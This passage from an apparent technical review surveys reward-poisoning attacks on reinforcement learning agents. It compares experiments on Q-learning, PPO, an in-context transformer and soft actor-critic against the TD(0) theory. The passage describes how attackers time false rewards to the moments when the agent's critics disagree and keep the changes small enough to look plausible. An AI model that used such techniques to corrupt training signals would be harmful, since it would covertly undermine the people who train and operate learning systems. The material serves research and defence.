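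For FrozenLake, the reported measure is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the true value of the learned policy and that of the best policy. This measures harm more directly than the error in the estimates, which has no upper limit. The difference can never exceed γ, but it reaches γ if the agent permanently turns away from the goal in just one square next to it. A large difference therefore doesn't show whether the agent fails from one square or from all of them.

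The robust learners faced much more corruption than the limit of 1/16 in Maity and Mitra's 2024 theorem. A simplified calculation suggests that the goal still looked worth reaching at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but only barely at 0.3. The calculation assumes that the noise in the goal reward is normal with a variance of 2, the most that the experiment allows, and that the learner discards the lowest fraction ε and the highest fraction ε of the rewards. This removes all the extreme penalties, but also more high true rewards than low ones. The estimated goal reward is about 0.70 at ε = 0.1, 0.40 at ε = 0.2 and 0.03 at ε = 0.3, compared with a true mean of 1.

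Capping rewards would also be less reliable than in the noiseless examples. With the same noise and ε = 0.1, a cap of ±5 keeps the average goal reward at about 0.4. At ε = 0.3, the average is slightly below zero even with a cap of ±2.

These tests are close to TD(0) because they use lookup tables and one-step updates, but the agent's choices add a difficulty that policy evaluation does not have. With a step size of 0.1, a single false goal reward of minus a billion lowers the estimate so much that it takes 175 true goal rewards in a row to make it positive again, and an agent that avoids the goal rarely receives those rewards.

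### False rewards of ordinary size

False rewards much closer to the true ones did little damage to Q-learning in an experiment in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 200 steps per episode. One square gave a reward of 1 per step, another gave 2, and the rest gave nothing. On 40% of steps, the attacker could add 1 to the reward, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged. Each attacker was a program that learned by trial and error how to lower a particular agent's true reward.

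After 100 episodes of learning, Q-learning earned an average of 225.6 per episode with true rewards and 224.7 under the attacker trained against it. An attacker trained against a different agent lowered Q-learning's average to 198.1, a loss of 12%. The attacker trained against Q-learning had only five rounds of training, compared with 300 for the other attacker, so its failure is weak evidence that Q-learning is safe.

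A large loss was unlikely because staying on the better square would still give more reward per step under attack. With 40% of rewards changed by at most 1, the attacker could lower that square's average reward only from 2 to 1.6 and raise the other's only from 1 to 1.4. The attacker could still slow the agent's learning or make the trip to the better square look less worthwhile. Even with true rewards, Q-learning scored far below the best possible score, which is close to 400, so it had not reliably learned the best policy.

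The paper also tested PPO, a widely used method that trains a neural network to choose actions, in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent saw small images and earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent next to the correct box. With 40% of steps poisoned, its average score fell 32%, from 123.5 to about 84. False rewards chosen at random lowered it to 92.9, so an attacker could cause about three quarters of the loss without tailoring them to the agent.

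PPO and the lookup-table agent faced different tasks and attack budgets. PPO also learns its policy directly instead of always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Its greater loss therefore does not show that neural networks are more vulnerable than lookup tables.

A third kind of agent, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), lost much more. Its designers had trained it on many similar grids so that it could work out a new one from its recent experience. Its weights stayed fixed during the attack, but the false rewards became part of that experience. In the 5 × 5 grid, its score fell from 306.8 to 143.5 under the attacker trained against it. When the transformer was instead trained on poisoned experience, an attacker trained against this version reduced its score only from 267.4 to 242.2. However, training on poisoned experience also lowered the transformer's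 score when all rewards were true.

### Testing which environments can be attacked

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a calculation for deciding whether an attacker can impose a policy while total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They tested it on four standard control problems and chose a harmful target for each. In Half-Cheetah, where a simulated robot should run forward, the target was to run backward. In MountainCar, the target was to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, it was to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, the attack succeeded if the agent did not reach the goal.

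Most of these problems do not meet the calculation's linearity assumption, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to produce features that make them approximately linear. Because this training is partly random, different runs gave different features for the same problem, and the calculation classified some versions as attackable and others as resistant. The researchers obtained 100 versions of each kind for every problem by stopping the training early and adjusting its settings by hand.

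They then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Problem | Predicted attackable: attack succeeded | Predicted resistant: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

A second measure was whether the total corruption grew more slowly later in training than at the start. The results matched the prediction in every attackable version and in 92% to 100% of the resistant ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show the sizes of the reward changes only in plots, so they are hard to compare with those in the other experiments.

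The predictions were accurate, but they apply to a particular set of learned features, not to the environment as a whole. Half-Cheetah appears equally often among the attackable and the resistant cases.

The failures in resistant versions are also weaker evidence than the successes. The same calculation produced both the prediction and the attack, so when it yielded no false rewards that would put the target policy ahead, the attack had little chance of success. A different attack might have done better, and even this one reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the versions predicted to be resistant. Some of those cases may not be real successes, because in FrozenLake an agent that had failed to learn would also count as successfully attacked.

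Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested how sensitive the classification is to errors in the attacker's model, using artificial environments with 20 states and 10 features. Moderate noise in the reward parameters hardly affected clear cases, but at the highest noise level, borderline cases kept their classification only 60% of the time. Small errors in the features could often change the classification, so an attacker who must estimate the victim's features may misjudge whether an attack will work.

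These experiments do not test what TD(0) converges to when a fixed fraction of rewards is false. Their total corruption grows more slowly than training time, and corruption of that kind would have no lasting effect if the policy were fixed.

### An agent with two value estimates

Some attackers time their attacks on deep agents by observing the agents' value estimates. In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network chooses actions and two others, called critics, estimate the values of those actions. Both critics learn from a one-step target similar to TD(0)'s. The target adds the observed reward to the lower of the two critics' estimates for the next state, plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

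The agent controlled a simulated radio transmitter that shared a band with licensed users. It set the transmission power and adjusted a panel that reflected the signal toward the receiver, and its reward was the data rate. The attacker lowered some rewards when the two critics' value estimates differed by an unusually large amount. In the main comparison, it lowered about one reward in eight by 1.5, which reduced the average reward by about 0.19 per step.

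Changing a reward by 1.5 would probably not look suspicious. If the simulated radio channels have an average power of 1, the data rate with the smaller panel is about 9 with random settings and about 11 with ideal settings. The false rewards then stay in a plausible range, but each change is more than half as large as the gain from random to ideal settings.

Tashman and Cherkaoui ran each experiment with ten random seeds and plotted the data rates, but did not state the percentage loss. More frequent or larger changes to the rewards lowered the data rate further, and the agent gained less from a larger panel when it was under attack. The attack did more damage than one that changed every second reward on a fixed schedule, although it falsified only about a quarter as many rewards.

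Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute the difference to timing, because the critics disagree when the agent is uncertain and a false reward has a large effect. The mean shift suggests another explanation. A fixed schedule ignores the state and the action, so it changes the average reward by about the same amount for every state and action. In a task that never ends, as here, this does not change the ranking of actions. Critics may disagree more often about some states and actions than others, and an attack that follows their disagreement would then change the ranking. An attack that hit the same states and actions as often as this one does, but at random times, would help to separate the two explanations.

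This kind of timing has no direct counterpart in TD(0), where a reward change moves the weights by the same amount however uncertain or wrong the current estimate is. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies on a property that plain TD(0) lacks, a link between the size of the temporal-difference error at a data point and the trained model's sensitivity. It concentrates the changes where that error is large.

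Unlike the TD(0) theory, the radio experiment also uses a discount factor of 1. Without discounting, the sum of future rewards in an endless task is usually infinite, so there is no finite true value to measure bias against. The agent also rescales its rewards before learning from them, which may remove part of a constant shift. The lower data rate therefore shows that the agent as a whole is vulnerable, but not how much of the drop was caused by errors in the value estimates.

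In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), Tashman and Cherkaoui gave a similar agent two simple protections: a cap on rewards and a filter based on their mean and variance. They report that the agent maintained its performance under attack. TD(0) has neither protection, so this result doesn't show how well it resists false rewards. Such a filter should easily catch a false reward of a million, but it could miss a change of 1.5 if data rates normally vary by that much.

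### Deployed systems

All of these attacks took place in simulations. They show what an attacker with access to the reward signal could do, but neither they nor the earlier example of the chatbot Tay are evidence that anyone has done so in a deployed system.

Papers on reward poisoning usually support their case for the threat with plausible scenarios, such as the hijacked sensors, fake users and hostile raters described earlier. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the case of developers who train agents on shared data that anyone can contribute. An attacker could poison part of this data without access to the developer's system. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for investigating such weaknesses before agents are widely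 used in industry and safety-critical work.

A real attack could be hard to recognise. The simulations compare each false reward with the true one, but the operator of a recommendation system sees only the recorded clicks. If fake clicks look like real ones, the operator would need other evidence, such as later purchases or account checks, to discover that the rewards were false.
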